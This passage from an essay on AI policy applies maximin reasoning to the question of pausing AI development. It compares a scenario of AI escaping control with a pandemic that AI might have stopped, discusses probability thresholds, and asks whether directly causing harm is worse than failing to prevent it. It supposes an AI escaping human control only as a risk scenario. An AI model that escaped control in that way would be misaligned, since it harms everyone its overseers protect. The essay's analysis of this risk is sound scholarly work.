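Existing estimates allow a rough comparison of the two scenarios. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics this century works out to about 0.33 percent over a ten-year pause. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI would have stopped such a pandemic when nothing else could, the pandemic scenario has a probability of about 0.033 percent, or 1 in 3,000. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction by AI were 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. If a pause has an even chance of preventing that extinction, the AI scenario has a probability of 0.19 or 1.5 percent. These numbers only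 illustrate the method, because the 1 in 10 and the even chance are guesses and the tournament asked about AI built at any time before 2100.

| Bar for both dangers | Using the superforecasters' figure for AI | Using the AI experts' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Neither gets in, so proceed | AI escape gets in, so pause |
| 1 in 1,000 | AI escape gets in, so pause | AI escape gets in, so pause |
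| 1 in 10,000 | Both get in, so a tie | Both get in, so a tie |

Every row treats the two dangers alike, yet maximin can favour proceeding, pausing or neither. Using a single bar prevents people from holding the other side to a higher standard of evidence, but it doesn't determine how high that standard should be. Someone who knows the estimates can therefore choose a bar that produces the answer they want. Governments could reduce the temptation to do this by agreeing on the bar before they look at the estimates, or by taking one from another field, as Price does with aviation.

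The length of the pause matters too. If the pause lasted a century, the pandemic scenario would have a probability of about 1 in 300 on the same assumptions. That is above a minimum of 1 in 1,000, so the scenario would be included, and pausing would tie with proceeding instead of being recommended.

### How directly the decision causes the harm

People who want to keep the pandemic out of the table can argue from responsibility rather than likelihood. If AI escapes control, the technology that the decision allowed kills people. If a pandemic strikes during a pause, somebody else made the disease, and the pause only removed one possible defence. Law and ordinary morality often treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. For example, a company that sells a poisonous medicine is responsible for the people it kills, but a company that gives up on research usually isn't responsible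 for the people its medicine would have saved.

Some statements of the precautionary principle include this distinction. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which both Gardiner and Hopster quote, applies "when an activity raises threats of harm". Developing AI is clearly such an activity, while a pause looks more like the absence of one. The distinction may also affect what can still be done to avoid harm. A government that pauses AI can prepare for pandemics in other ways, such as by stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases, but if an AI has already escaped, there may be nothing left to try.

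This argument is strongest for a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system itself. It is weaker for a government, because imposing a binding pause means actively stopping people from building something they want to build. If that technology would have saved everyone, the government would be more like a regulator that blocked a working vaccine than a company that never invented one. A government that lets development continue isn't building the AI either, so judged by directness, it might be more responsible for the deaths that follow from a pause than for those that follow from permitting AI. Hopster remarks that it makes no substantive difference whether people describe a precaution as acting or refraining, since they can usually redescribe one as the other.

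Maximin compares only outcomes, so it ignores whether a government's own policy directly caused extinction. A government could include this distinction by giving extinction a lower value when its policy was the direct cause. If it counted extinction by AI as −1 and extinction by the pandemic as 0, maximin would favour the pause. But any penalty, however small, would produce the same result, and that result would depend almost entirely on a moral view about causing harm rather than on worst-case reasoning.

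A better reason for treating the candidates differently is that other defences might stop a pandemic. But this only lowers the probability of scenario 3, and the 1 in 10 chance in the estimate above already allows for it. Excluding the pandemic because it is indirect would count the same reason twice.
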